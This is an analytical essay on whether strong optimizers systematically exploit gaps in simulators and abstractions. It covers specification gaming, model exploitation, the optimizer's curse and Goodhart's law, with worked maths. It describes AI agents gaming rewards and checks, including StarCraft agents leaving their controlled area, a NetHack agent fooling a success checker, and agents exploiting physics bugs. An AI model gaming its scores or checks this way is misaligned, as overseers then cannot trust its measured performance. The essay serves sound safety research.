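# Whether strong optimization finds the gaps beneath its designers' abstractions

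## What the claim says and what would count for or against it

In computing, optimization means searching through many possible solutions for those that score best on some measure. The search usually runs inside a simplified version of the real problem, such as a physics simulator, and sometimes the winning solution works only because of something the simplification left out. *Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, gives a small example from a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which was possible only because of a bug in the simulated physics. Some researchers think cases like this show a general tendency of powerful search. The rival explanation is that they come from a handful of badly built simulators and test programs.

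### Abstractions and what carries them out

An *abstraction* is a description of a system that keeps some features and leaves out the lower-level detail that produces them. *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, a 2002 essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky on Joel on Software, uses TCP, the protocol behind web pages and e-mail, as its main example. TCP delivers messages complete and in order, but it runs on top of a cruder protocol, IP, which may lose, damage or reorder pieces of a message. TCP hides this by checking what arrives, putting it in order and getting new copies of missing pieces, so people who use TCP usually don't have to think about IP. But if the network cable is severed, the message does not arrive, and on an overloaded connection it arrives very slowly. Spolsky calls these failures leaks and states a general law: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

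Other programmers have objected to the law's wording. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* quotes a reply that calls the law dogmatic and offers the counterexample of software for arithmetic on very large whole numbers, which behaves the same whatever multiplication the processor provides. (Its speed does vary, so whether this abstraction leaks depends on whether speed counts.) An essay on HackerNoon complains that the law is hard to disprove because its defender can call any abstraction without leaks trivial. Even if the law were true, it would be limited evidence about optimizers, because Spolsky's leaks are mostly nuisances, such as a slow database query or a lost e-mail, which don't help a search find high scores.

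The *lower layer* is whatever carries out the abstraction, such as the integrator under simulated physics (the routine that advances the motion in small time steps), the emulator under a video game, or the silicon under a logic gate. A *gap* is a behaviour that the lower layer allows and that the abstraction rules out or does not mention. The security researcher Thomas Dullien formalized the idea in a 2017 paper, *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. Dullien treats a program as an emulator for the machine its programmer had in mind, and sorts the states of the real computer into three groups: those that represent a state of the intended machine, those that occur only on the way from one intended state to the next, and all the rest, called "weird states", which have no meaning at the level of the intended machine. A computer can enter a weird state through a programmer's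 mistake, a hardware fault or an error in copying the program.

The implementation determines how useful those states are to an attacker. Dullien wrote the same small password server twice, storing the data in linked lists in one version and in a plain array in the other. An attacker who could flip a single bit of memory could extract someone else's secret from the linked-list version, but Dullien proved that the same ability gave the attacker no significant advantage against the array version. Dullien still considers unexploitable software the exception when an attacker has enough time to prepare.

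An *optimizer* is any process that tries candidates and keeps those that score best. Evolutionary algorithms copy the best candidates with random changes, reinforcement learning uses trial and error with a numerical reward, and planning compares courses of action inside a model before taking one. The *proxy score* is the number used to rank candidates, as distinct from the value the designer wants. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an engineer who wants a stable gait for a legged robot and scores each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly the optimizer selects, for instance how many candidates it tries for each one it keeps. An *exploit* is a high-scoring solution that depends on a gap.

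### Three faults that look alike

*Specification gaming* means meeting the literal objective without the intended result, and it includes more than exploiting gaps beneath an abstraction. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, lists three cases: a boat in a racing game that loops around a harbour for points and never finishes the race, a tic-tac-toe program that wins by crashing its opponents' software, and simulated robots that wiggle up walls. If the abstraction were exactly true in each case, with faultless physics and opponents that could not crash, the crashing move and the wall-climbing would no longer work, because they depend on gaps. The boat would still loop, because its designers rewarded the wrong thing.

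A different fault appears when the simulator is itself learned. Engineers can train a neural network to predict what happens next in an environment, and then train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) inside the network's predictions. This risks *model exploitation*, which *RENEW* (2026) defines as the policy reaching situations that the learned model gets wrong and earning high returns there that do not carry over to the true environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a 2018 case in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned imitation of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the imitation monsters from ever firing. This worked because the network was wrong about situations far from its training data, not because anyone had written a bug.

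In that case, the designers' abstraction was Doom, the lower layer was the network simulating it, and the vanishing fireballs were a gap between the two. Learned models also serve as judges, supplying the reward instead of simulating the world. An error in a judge counts as a badly chosen reward. Since the claim is about gaps, it covers learned models only when they stand in for the world.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, precisely distinguishes reward hacking from model exploitation. It defines reward hacking as a case where, in the same environment, policy A earns more than policy B under one reward function but less under another. In model exploitation, the reward function stays the same but the rules for how one state follows another differ, so that A earns more than B under the model but less in the true environment. Such a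 reversal can exist without being exploited, because the optimizer may never come near the two policies.

Engineers distinguish the faults because they need different repairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists reward hacking and simulator bugs separately in its table of common failures. Its first check for reward hacking is whether the reward contains a loophole, and its first check for a simulator bug is whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behaviour. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly divides problems with robot simulators into wrong dynamics, training that misses situations the robot will meet, and success tests that count failures as successes.

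It can be hard to tell a flawed environment from a flawed reward. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that ran outside the area where the learning program controlled them. The game's own, fairly competent AI then took over and won the battles. The researchers changed the logic at the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues file the case under flawed environments. If the researchers had instead penalized the agents for leaving, it would have gone under flawed rewards. Classifying a fault by how it was repaired is unsatisfactory, and asking what would happen if the abstraction were true gives a more consistent answer. Here the designers assumed that the learning agents would do the fighting, and the winning strategy depended on that assumption being false.

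Roboticists use a broader term, the *reality gap*, for the difference between a simulator and the physical system it represents. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) applies it to any discrepancy between a simulated result and its real counterpart. Many such discrepancies involve no exploit. For example, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that simulators usually treat a robot's limbs as rigid, while real limbs bend and vibrate under load. A policy trained with rigid limbs may just make the real robot shake. The failure counts as an exploit only if the policy scored well in simulation because of the error.

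### Four statements in one

The claim that optimizers find gaps bundles together four statements:

1. Gaps exist beneath the abstraction.
2. The search can reach them.
3. Solutions that use them score better than honest ones, meaning solutions that would do just as well if the abstraction were true.
4. More optimization pressure makes the search likelier to settle on a solution that uses a gap.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails. The tic-tac-toe contest, for example, used an unbounded board, and the opponents' software ran out of memory when it tried to represent a move very far away. Lehman and colleagues report that the winning program could request such a move only because of the way it encoded its choices. With a narrower encoding, the gap would still have existed, but the program could not have reached it.

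An agent may gain little from exploiting a gap within its reach. OpenAI's researchers trained agents to play Minecraft, where a glitch in the recipe book could make an item appear in the inventory without any crafting. The agents were rewarded for these phantom items too. Agents that started from a broad model of human play settled on the trick, but those that started from a model of the opening minutes, when people reliably craft real tools, did not. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the trick becomes less useful once an agent can craft properly, because phantom tools cannot mine anything and the larger rewards come later.

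CeSIA's *Optimization*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, states that optimization amplifies outcomes that were unlikely to begin with. Suppose that one candidate in a million uses a gap and outscores every honest candidate. A search that draws 1,000 candidates independently and keeps the best has about a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in an exploit. With a million candidates the chance is 63 per cent, and with ten million it is above 99.99 per cent. But if exploits score worse than the best honest solutions, more search makes it less likely to end in one. Real optimizers also build on their earlier candidates, so a longer run may be spent refining an honest solution and never sample the exploit.

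### Two views and what follows from each

The *systematic view* is that optimizers tend to find gaps in any abstraction, however carefully its designers implement it. Krakovna and colleagues hold that the real problem with the sliding walker was "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. The designer had assumed something false about the physics, and the designer of a traffic-routing system could just as easily assume, wrongly, that the routing software has no security holes. Dharna and colleagues make the stronger claim that a system will reach outside its intended sandbox if it can achieve its goal that way.

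On the *sloppy-implementation view*, the known exploits come from a few careless implementations and largely disappear once someone fixes them. Krakovna and colleagues reject a related view, that such cases are amusing but irrelevant to the real world, where there are no simulator bugs. A defender of the sloppy-implementation view can make a better case by granting that real systems have bugs too, and arguing that careful engineering makes them so rare, or so hard to reach, that search ends in solutions that don't exploit them.

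The two views disagree most clearly about careful work. On the systematic view, a strong enough search should still find exploits in a well-tested physics engine, a processor that meets its specification or a program with a correctness proof, while on the sloppy-implementation view it should find few or none. Defenders of either view can always explain away a contrary result afterwards, by calling a failed implementation careless or a fruitless search too weak, and the dispute then becomes as hard to settle as the one over Spolsky's law. Evidence counts most when someone can judge the care of the implementation and the strength of the search without looking at the outcome.

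A patch that closes the exploit it targets does little to decide between the two views, because both allow for it. What optimization does after the patch matters more. In the 1990s Karl Sims patched the physics under his evolving virtual creatures, and evolution went on to produce physically valid ways of moving. OpenAI's researchers walled in the players of a simulated game of hide-and-seek, and further training turned up new faults in the physics engine. The systematic view predicts a series of new exploits, but a simulator that began with half a dozen bugs would also produce one. It is more informative to see whether each new exploit takes much more search to find than the last, and whether new exploits eventually stop appearing.

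A cleaner test is to strengthen the search while keeping the implementation fixed. Krakovna and colleagues expect a very good algorithm to find intricate unintended solutions that a poorer one misses. If they are right, the share of runs that end in exploits should rise as the search gets stronger, even in environments where weaker optimizers behaved well. The sloppy-implementation view also allows for some rise in a buggy environment, but it implies that the share stays near zero in a sound one.

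Published cases are least useful for estimating how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were. Exploits should occur across most kinds of task and tool if the systematic view is right, and cluster in a few simulators and scoring scripts if it is wrong. To tell which, researchers need a fixed set of tasks and a count of runs both with and without exploits. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) takes this approach to language models in eight settings, three of them coding tasks, although specification gaming includes badly chosen objectives as well as gaps beneath the designers' abstractions.

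## Arguments from the nature of search, and the replies

Part of the case for the systematic view doesn't depend on experiments, because it rests on how selection affects rare events and small mistakes. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the simplest version in a 2018 essay, *Optimization Amplifies*. Drawing many candidates and keeping the best makes a rare outcome likely, as with the one-in-a-million exploit.

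Small mistakes about the target also matter more as the search gets stronger. Garrabrant imagines drawing random numbers between 0 and 1 and picking the one furthest from 0.499. The top of the range is only 0.002 further away than the bottom. With ten numbers, the pick comes from the top end about 51 per cent of the time. With 1,000 it comes from the top about 93 per cent of the time, and with 10,000 it comes from the bottom only about once in a billion tries. If the target is 0.501 instead, a strong search almost always picks a number near 0, while a weak one still picks from either end about equally often. Garrabrant concludes that under strong optimization even a roughly right result takes a nearly exact understanding of the system. On this reasoning, a simulator with tiny errors may be good enough for an engineer who tries a dozen designs but not for one who lets a program try a million.

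The essay opens with a puzzle that suggests a limit to the argument. The number 82,000 is written with only 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. As of 2018, nobody had proved whether any number above 1 does the same in bases 2 through 6, though a rough probability estimate suggests that none does. One commenter objected that if no such number exists, creating a superintelligence will not change that. Selection can make an unlikely find nearly certain but cannot produce an impossible one, so the argument needs a separate reason to expect that gaps exist.

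Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, argues from the idea of a *rich domain*. A domain is rich if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search, and if its known mechanics don't let them rule out particular outcomes. Tic-tac-toe on paper isn't rich, because people can list every position, but chess played in a room is. Yudkowsky explained ideas about AI safety on the website Arbital, where the page *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists moves that the rules of chess don't mention, such as bribing the referee, swapping pieces while the opponent looks away, or making a badly designed circuit act as a radio to reach the internet. But Yudkowsky concedes on the same page that some physical connections are useless. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, for example, but he doubts that even a very capable AI could get any controllable effect out of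 that.

### Why designers miss what a search finds

Designers could close any gap they knew about, so the argument also needs an explanation of why they overlook the gaps that an optimizer uses. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that a program will approach a task roughly as a person would. People bring common sense and physical intuition to a game, so its designers leave many constraints unwritten, but a learning agent has to obey only the constraints that someone has implemented. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their collection of cases that optimization pressure "does not respect the nominal boundaries of a task".

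Krakovna and colleagues add that designers usually make the false assumptions behind an exploit without realizing it. In their traffic-routing example, the designer may never have considered that the software could have a security hole. They expect such omissions to become more common as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

Testing does not help much with an omission of this kind, because the same picture of the system guides both the implementation and the tests. Someone who never thought about two objects overlapping will write neither code to prevent it nor a test to detect it. The simulator then passes every test, and its remaining gaps are concentrated where nobody looked. Random testing avoids the designer's preconceptions but tends to miss rare faults. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center makes a related point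 about AI systems, that a failure too rare for random sampling to detect can become much more likely when conditions change. An optimizer changes the conditions because it moves away from typical inputs towards whatever scores well.

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a fictional dialogue about computer security, gives a numerical example of the difference between random inputs and deliberately chosen ones. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Random inputs at a billion per second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may find one. Yudkowsky's security expert says that the attacker's hostility matters less than the selection, because any process that favours unusual states can reach parts of the system that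 the designer failed to imagine.

Some people are better than others at noticing their own assumptions. In *The Security Mindset* (Schneier on Security, 2008), the security specialist Bruce Schneier describes a children's ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants by post. His friend was surprised that ants could be posted, while Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card. People also gain experience with well-known kinds of system. In Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the builder of a simple website can look up standard defences and reuse software that others have checked, while the builder of something very new has to invent the precautions. This gives some support to the sloppy-implementation view, since it implies that gaps should become scarcer as a kind of simulator matures.

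### What happens after a repair

Proponents also expect that closing one route will lead the search to the next. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI told to produce human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that no penalty covers, then to paying people to administer heroin. Each penalty excludes what the programmers had in mind, and the best remaining plan is usually very similar to the one they excluded. Businesses do something similar when they respond to a government ban on a profitable practice by adopting the nearest legal equivalent.

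Arbital attaches conditions to this prediction. The system must be searching for whatever meets its criterion, so that it can replace a blocked plan with a similar one. The domain must be rich enough to contain close substitutes. In tic-tac-toe, an agent forbidden to play in the centre has no other square that works almost as well. The designers must also be unable to state exactly what they value. Chess programs avoid this problem because the rules define checkmate completely.

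The happiness example concerns a badly chosen goal, and it applies only partly to gaps beneath an abstraction. Penalizing a behaviour leaves its cause in place, but repairing a simulator can remove the cause. If simulated collisions create energy from nothing, penalizing one way of bouncing may only lead the search to another, while correcting the collision routine ends every exploit that depends on the extra energy. Exploits of unrelated faults would remain, and the search would move to whichever of those scored highest.

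Yudkowsky's security dialogue similarly distinguishes adding obstacles from dropping an assumption. A programmer worried about thieves might encrypt the file of passwords and hide the key elsewhere, but a thief who can read the disk directly may get both. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can compare but not unscramble, so security no longer depends on keeping the file secret. The equivalent for simulated friction is less obvious, since the designer has to assume something about how surfaces behave.

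### Reaching the gap, and profiting from it

Yudkowsky's kilobyte example also shows how much the argument depends on the kind of search. Only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is harmful, so Garrabrant's method of drawing many candidates and keeping the best would need about 10²³⁰⁰ draws to find one, which no computer will ever make. The attacker finds one by understanding the program, but most of the optimizers in the well-known cases had no such understanding. Evolution and reinforcement learning build on small improvements, so they can reach a gap only if most of the steps toward it are improvements.

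Some gaps offer such a path. If a simulated body gains a little energy from each hard landing, a slightly harder landing scores slightly better, and the search can climb from there. A security hole that opens only for one exact string gives no reward until the string is complete, so an ordinary evolutionary search could run indefinitely without finding it. According to this reply, simulators of continuous physics are unusually easy to exploit because their errors come in degrees, so they are a poor guide to software whose faults are all-or-nothing.

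Proponents can answer that stronger systems need less of a path. Dharna and colleagues describe agents learning to play NetHack, a dungeon game in which one task was to reach a character called the Oracle. One agent, trained with rewards derived from a language model's judgement of progress, succeeded 40 per cent of the time. It had learned to eat a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate, and to wait until a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance. The program that checked for success counted the disguised monster as the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found the trick in the same environment. The researchers suspected that better exploration had exposed their agent to rarer parts of the game, but this is a conjecture about a single case.

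There is also evidence that a search's starting point can change how much it depends on a path of gradual improvements. Gan and Isola (2026) compared small and large neural networks by varying their trained weights, the numbers that determine what a network does. Around a small network, versions that did well at a new task were so rare that finding one required a method such as gradient descent, which improves the weights step by step. Around a large pretrained network, they were common enough for random sampling to find them quickly. The tasks were ordinary, such as mathematics, programming and chemistry, so the result is not direct evidence about exploits. If exploits are also common around large pretrained models, the need for a path will protect designers less than it used to.

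Even when a search can reach a gap, optimization favors exploiting it only if that scores higher than legitimate solutions. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes this point about a main AI system and a weaker helper that assists in training or checking it. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if the helper's output is its training signal, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of that output. Similarly, a simulator error in how light reflects off water doesn't help a robot scored on walking. Where the score has a maximum and legitimate solutions reach it, as in a pass-fail test, an exploit can at best tie. Scores for speed or distance have no such maximum, so an error that creates energy from nothing may beat any legitimate solution.

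Proponents reply that an optimizer needs to find only one profitable gap among many, and that an exploit can prevail because it is easier to learn than the intended behavior. In the StarCraft II case, running out of bounds took far less skill than coordinating several units in a battle. An agent may therefore settle on an exploit long before it can play well enough for the intended strategy to be as rewarding. But the Minecraft agents that could already craft properly had little need for the recipe-book glitch, which suggests that some exploits are a stage in learning that a more capable agent would skip.

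### Learned habits and fresh search

Another reply is that a trained neural network may not search at all when it acts. Beren Millidge's 2022 essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways of solving problems. A *direct optimizer* works out the best response to each new situation, like a chess program that examines possible continuations before every move. An *amortized optimizer* learns from examples a general rule for going straight from a situation to a response. Learning the rule takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little, so the initial computation is spread, or amortized, over many uses.

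The difference matters most when computing power grows. A direct optimizer with unlimited computation finds the best solution, however strange, and may behave very differently than it did before. An amortized optimizer with unlimited computation becomes a perfect model of the solutions in its training data. If those data contain no exploits, Millidge argues, more computation should make the system safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes badly. By this account, a network that learned to walk in a sound simulator would keep walking the same way in a faulty one, rather than start searching for bugs.

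This is a good reason to expect fewer exploits after training, but it gives little reason to expect fewer during training. Millidge agrees that reinforcement learning optimizes while it forms the habits. If the training simulator has a gap that increases reward, the habit that forms may be the exploit, and the network will repeat it without any further search. Developers can also use more computation to generate more experience, which gives training more chances to find a gap.

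Practical systems also don't fit neatly into one type. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a trained network to suggest promising moves and then searched ahead from them. Millidge expected advanced AI to be a similar mixture, relying mostly on amortization, but was openly unsure. A network might also learn to search internally. Millidge thought this would be hard within a single pass through the network, because the number of steps is fixed. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that training would favour a compact search procedure if space in the network were scarce, but that current networks have parameters to spare. The researcher John Wentworth replied that the existence of general-purpose heuristics and the recursive structure of search are both reasons for training to favour search after all.

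Millidge's essay is out of date in one respect. It describes prompting a language model to reason in steps as a very basic form of direct optimization. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the search from training to when the model is used. A model that drafts a solution, runs it and revises it according to the score is searching in the sense that matters here, even if each step is a learned habit.

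### Agents that do not maximize a score

Alex Turner's objection concerns what designers should want an agent to care about. Turner imagines a mother who can give her child either a desire to work hard or a desire to do whatever she would judge to be hard work. The second desire gives the child a reason to look for ways to fool her. Turner thinks much of the worry about optimizers comes from imagining only a child with the second desire. Turner's 2022 essay *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* argues that an agent's values direct its search rather than being what it searches against, so they need not withstand every possible attempt to fool them. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking will avoid plans that would deceive it, because being deceived would defeat its purposes.

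Applied to gaps, Turner's argument suggests that an agent that cared about walking would recognize sliding on a physics bug as a failure to walk. Krakovna and colleagues leave open a similar question, whether designers can build agents that correct false assumptions about a task instead of gaming them. Producing such an agent is difficult. If developers train it by rewarding high scores in a simulator, the training that shapes its values is itself an optimizer, and may teach it to like whatever the simulator mistakenly rewarded. Turner's argument also doesn't apply to evolutionary algorithms and simple learned controllers, which have no understanding of walking.

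An agent with good values can still make honest mistakes. Suppose it wants to cross a room, considers a million plans and chooses the one its model of the world rates highest. That plan may be rated highest because of an error in the model, an effect that mathematicians have worked out under stated conditions. Turner replies that sensible agents consider a few plans rather than searching for the highest-rated of all the plans they could conceive. That helps if the process that generates those few plans does not tend to produce ones the model overrates.

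Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar point in an exchange beneath Arbital's page. Christiano doubted anyone would build a system to maximize a goal with a list of penalties attached, because the approach looked hopeless to him. He suggested that advanced AI might not pursue explicit goals at all. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives, once specified in detail, would turn out to involve maximizing over a rich space.

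### What experiments could settle

They disagree largely about what people will build, and no experiment on today's simulators can settle that. A proof can settle whether a small, exactly defined system such as tic-tac-toe contains any gap. Experiments could test several of the other disputes. To find out how much a search needs a gradual path to a gap, researchers could plant two gaps with the same final reward in one simulator and then strengthen the search. The simulator would reward each step towards the first gap, while the second would require an exact sequence of actions. If stronger optimizers kept finding only the first, engineers could concentrate on errors that come in degrees.

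Millidge's distinction also implies that if researchers train a network in an environment without gaps and introduce one afterwards, a purely amortized policy should rarely exploit it, however much computation went into training. A planner whose model includes the gap should exploit it more often the longer it plans. Researchers could similarly test Turner's view with an agent that can recognize an exploit as a failure to do the task. They would need to check that the agent can distinguish the exploit from doing the task, reward the exploit more highly, and record which one the agent chooses as they give it more time to search.

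## Mathematical results on maximizing an imperfect score or model

A search that keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to keep one whose score is too high, even if the scores are right on average. Smith and Winkler (*The Optimizer's Curse*, 2006) showed this for managers who rank projects by estimated value, and the same arithmetic applies to a program that ranks designs in a simulator. Whether the effect does harm depends on how large the errors can get and which candidates have them.

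### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a manager chooses among three projects that are each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the manager picks the project with the highest estimate, and that estimate is too high by an average of 0.85. The average overestimate is 1.03 with four projects and 1.54 with ten, and it keeps growing, though more and more slowly, as projects are added.

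A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) requires neither the bell curve nor the independence. The manager chose the project with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best project's. Its true value is no higher than the truly best project's. Its estimate must therefore overshoot by at least as much as the truly best project's does. The overshoot for the truly best project averages zero, so the overshoot for the chosen project averages zero or more.

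A manager can overestimate a project without choosing badly. The manager in the example loses nothing, because all three projects are worthless. If their true values are −1, 0 and 1, the manager picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overestimates the chosen project by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler originally printed 0.22 for this case, but they corrected the figure in 2007, explaining that their simulation model had contained an error.

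Errors shared by all the options do less damage. Smith and Winkler compare two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and a manager who picks the option with the higher estimate will then pick an overestimated one. If the errors always match, the chance is 50 per cent and the chosen estimate is right on average. By the same logic, a simulator that overestimates every walking robot equally will mislead a search less than one that overestimates a few unusual gaits.

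Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with what the manager already believed, which pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values. They prove that this removes the average disappointment. Ben-Haim asks where the manager would get the necessary probabilities. This problem is worse for gaps beneath an abstraction, because a designer who doesn't know about a gap will give it no probability.

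### How much of a high score is error

We can see what selection does to true value by writing the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) list several ways in which optimizing hard for a measure can fail. They call the failure that comes from simple added noise "regressional".

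If V and X are independent and normal, both with an average of zero, the average true value of candidates that score t is

t × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A candidate that scores 6 is then worth 3 on average, and the other 3 points are error. If the error's standard deviation is only a tenth of the true value's, error makes up about 1 per cent of a high score.

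In this model, the search still benefits from more candidates. With both standard deviations equal to 1, the best-scoring of 10 candidates has an average true value of about 1.1, and the best-scoring of 10,000 has about 2.7. A perfect score would have given 1.5 and 3.9. The noise reduces the gain by about 29 per cent regardless of the number of candidates, but adding candidates never makes the result worse. So the optimizer's curse alone does not support the systematic view that stronger search should increasingly end in exploits.

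### When strong selection gains nothing

The result changes if very large errors are less rare than a bell curve allows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what happens to V among candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t, as t rises without limit. They prove that the average true value of those candidates falls back to the average for all candidates, as if nobody had selected at all, when four conditions hold:

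- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is *subexponential*. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors of this kind, the chance that X₁ + X₂ exceeds x, divided by the chance that one error alone exceeds x, approaches 2 as x grows. In other words, a very large total almost always comes from one very large error.
- Large values of V are sufficiently rarer than large errors. For some power p greater than 1, tᵖ × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

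An error whose chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³ meets these conditions if V is normal. About 97 per cent of such errors that exceed 100 also exceed 101, so once an error is large, a slightly larger one is hardly any rarer. By contrast, fewer than 1 per cent of normally distributed values that lie at least 4 standard deviations above the average also lie at least 5 above it. If both V and X are normal, a very high score most likely comes from a fairly high V and a fairly high X, whereas if X has the heavier tail, it most likely comes from an enormous error and an ordinary V.

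Kwa and colleagues also prove that selection raises the average true value without limit if V and X are independent, V has a finite average and no upper limit, and Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows. Normally distributed errors meet the last condition. Some errors meet the conditions of neither theorem. For example, if X is exponential, so that Pr(X > t) falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time t increases by 1, and V is standard normal (an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), the average true value levels off at 1.

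Simulators could plausibly produce either kind of error. Suppose a faulty collision routine adds a fixed amount of energy at each landing, and each further landing is half as likely as the one before. The chance of an error larger than x then falls exponentially as x grows. But if the routine multiplies the energy by 1.5 at each landing, that chance falls only roughly as 1/x^1.7, which is a heavy tail. A fault that compounds is therefore more dangerous under strong selection than one that adds up, even if both errors are equally small after one landing.

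Both theorems describe a limit that no real search reaches, so Kwa and colleagues also simulated searches of between 1 and 65,536 candidates. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and, in most cases, X a standard deviation of 1. With these values, the score's correlation with true value is about 0.89, so a designer who checked ordinary candidates would find it trustworthy. With normal errors, the true value of the top-scoring candidate rose steadily as the search grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then fell, and in five of the six combinations the decline began at roughly 100 to 1,000 candidates. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose noticeably above zero.

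It is hard to check whether an actual system has heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues sampled between 16,000 and 30,000 pieces of text and scored them with two learned reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. Because sampling gives little information about extremes, they also searched for text with unusually high scores, and found only small gains. They still could not rule out heavy tails, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of the length they used.

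### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Developers often try to limit the damage from a faulty score by penalizing a policy for departing from its original behaviour. They usually measure the departure by KL divergence, which compares how likely each outcome is before and after training. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score's error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence, but a true value no better than the original policy's.

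Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally gets an extremely high score. Suppose the original policy makes an error that adds a million points to its score once in a trillion attempts. A new policy that does so once in 10,000 attempts raises the average score by 100, and its divergence from the original is about 0.002. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the original policy would make a million-point error so rarely that raising the rate to once in 10,000 attempts would require a divergence of about 50 million.

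The theorem proves that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think training would more often produce other policies. They deliberately produced a similar failure by training a small language model on a score that included a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Midway through training, its text was still reasonable but used the word a little too often. By the end, it was writing "the" over and over and getting scores above a billion.

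### Errors that depend on the candidate

The independence condition has drawn the most criticism. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the 2023 essay that grew into the paper, calls the condition implausible because a score usually works in familiar circumstances and breaks down in strange ones. For example, smiling faces are normally a sign of happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. The authors replied that this kind of failure is probably more important overall, but that they wanted to show that things can go wrong even when the error is independent.

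*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the essay's technical appendix, also proves that with independent errors, selection never gives a worse average V than picking at random. For any fixed error, requiring a higher total means requiring a higher V, which cannot lower the average V. Another commenter on the essay objected to the word "catastrophic" because the worst result is only a return to the average before selection. This guarantee no longer holds when errors depend on the candidate. For example, a simulated gait that scores well by passing one leg through the other may make a real robot fall over, which is worse than a random shuffle.

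Errors can be small, well-behaved and right on average at every level of true value, and still make a strong search fail. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value, V, is standard normal. The score is exact for candidates with V below −1 or above 1, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for those in between. If every candidate had that error, stronger selection would raise the average V without limit. Making the score exact for the best candidates stops the search from finding them, because mediocre candidates with large positive errors far outnumber them among the top scorers. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the average V at 0. It is actually 1, because selection also favours the top of the middle range, but their point stands.

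### A rare bug

Many gaps in simulators are closer to all-or-nothing faults than to noise. Suppose that the true value V is standard normal and that one candidate in 1,000, regardless of V, triggers a bug that adds 100 points to an otherwise exact score. A search draws candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Candidates | Chance of picking the bug | Average true value | Average true value without the bug |
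|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 2,500 | 92% | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 2.5 | 4.4 |

With 10 candidates the bug hardly matters, and a designer who tested the simulator at that scale would probably never see it. With 10,000, about ten candidates trigger the bug, and all of them outscore every candidate that doesn't. The search is then choosing the best of about ten, so its result is no better than that of a search with only 10 candidates. Results are worst at around 2,500 candidates, where the search will probably find the bug but has only two or three buggy candidates to choose from.

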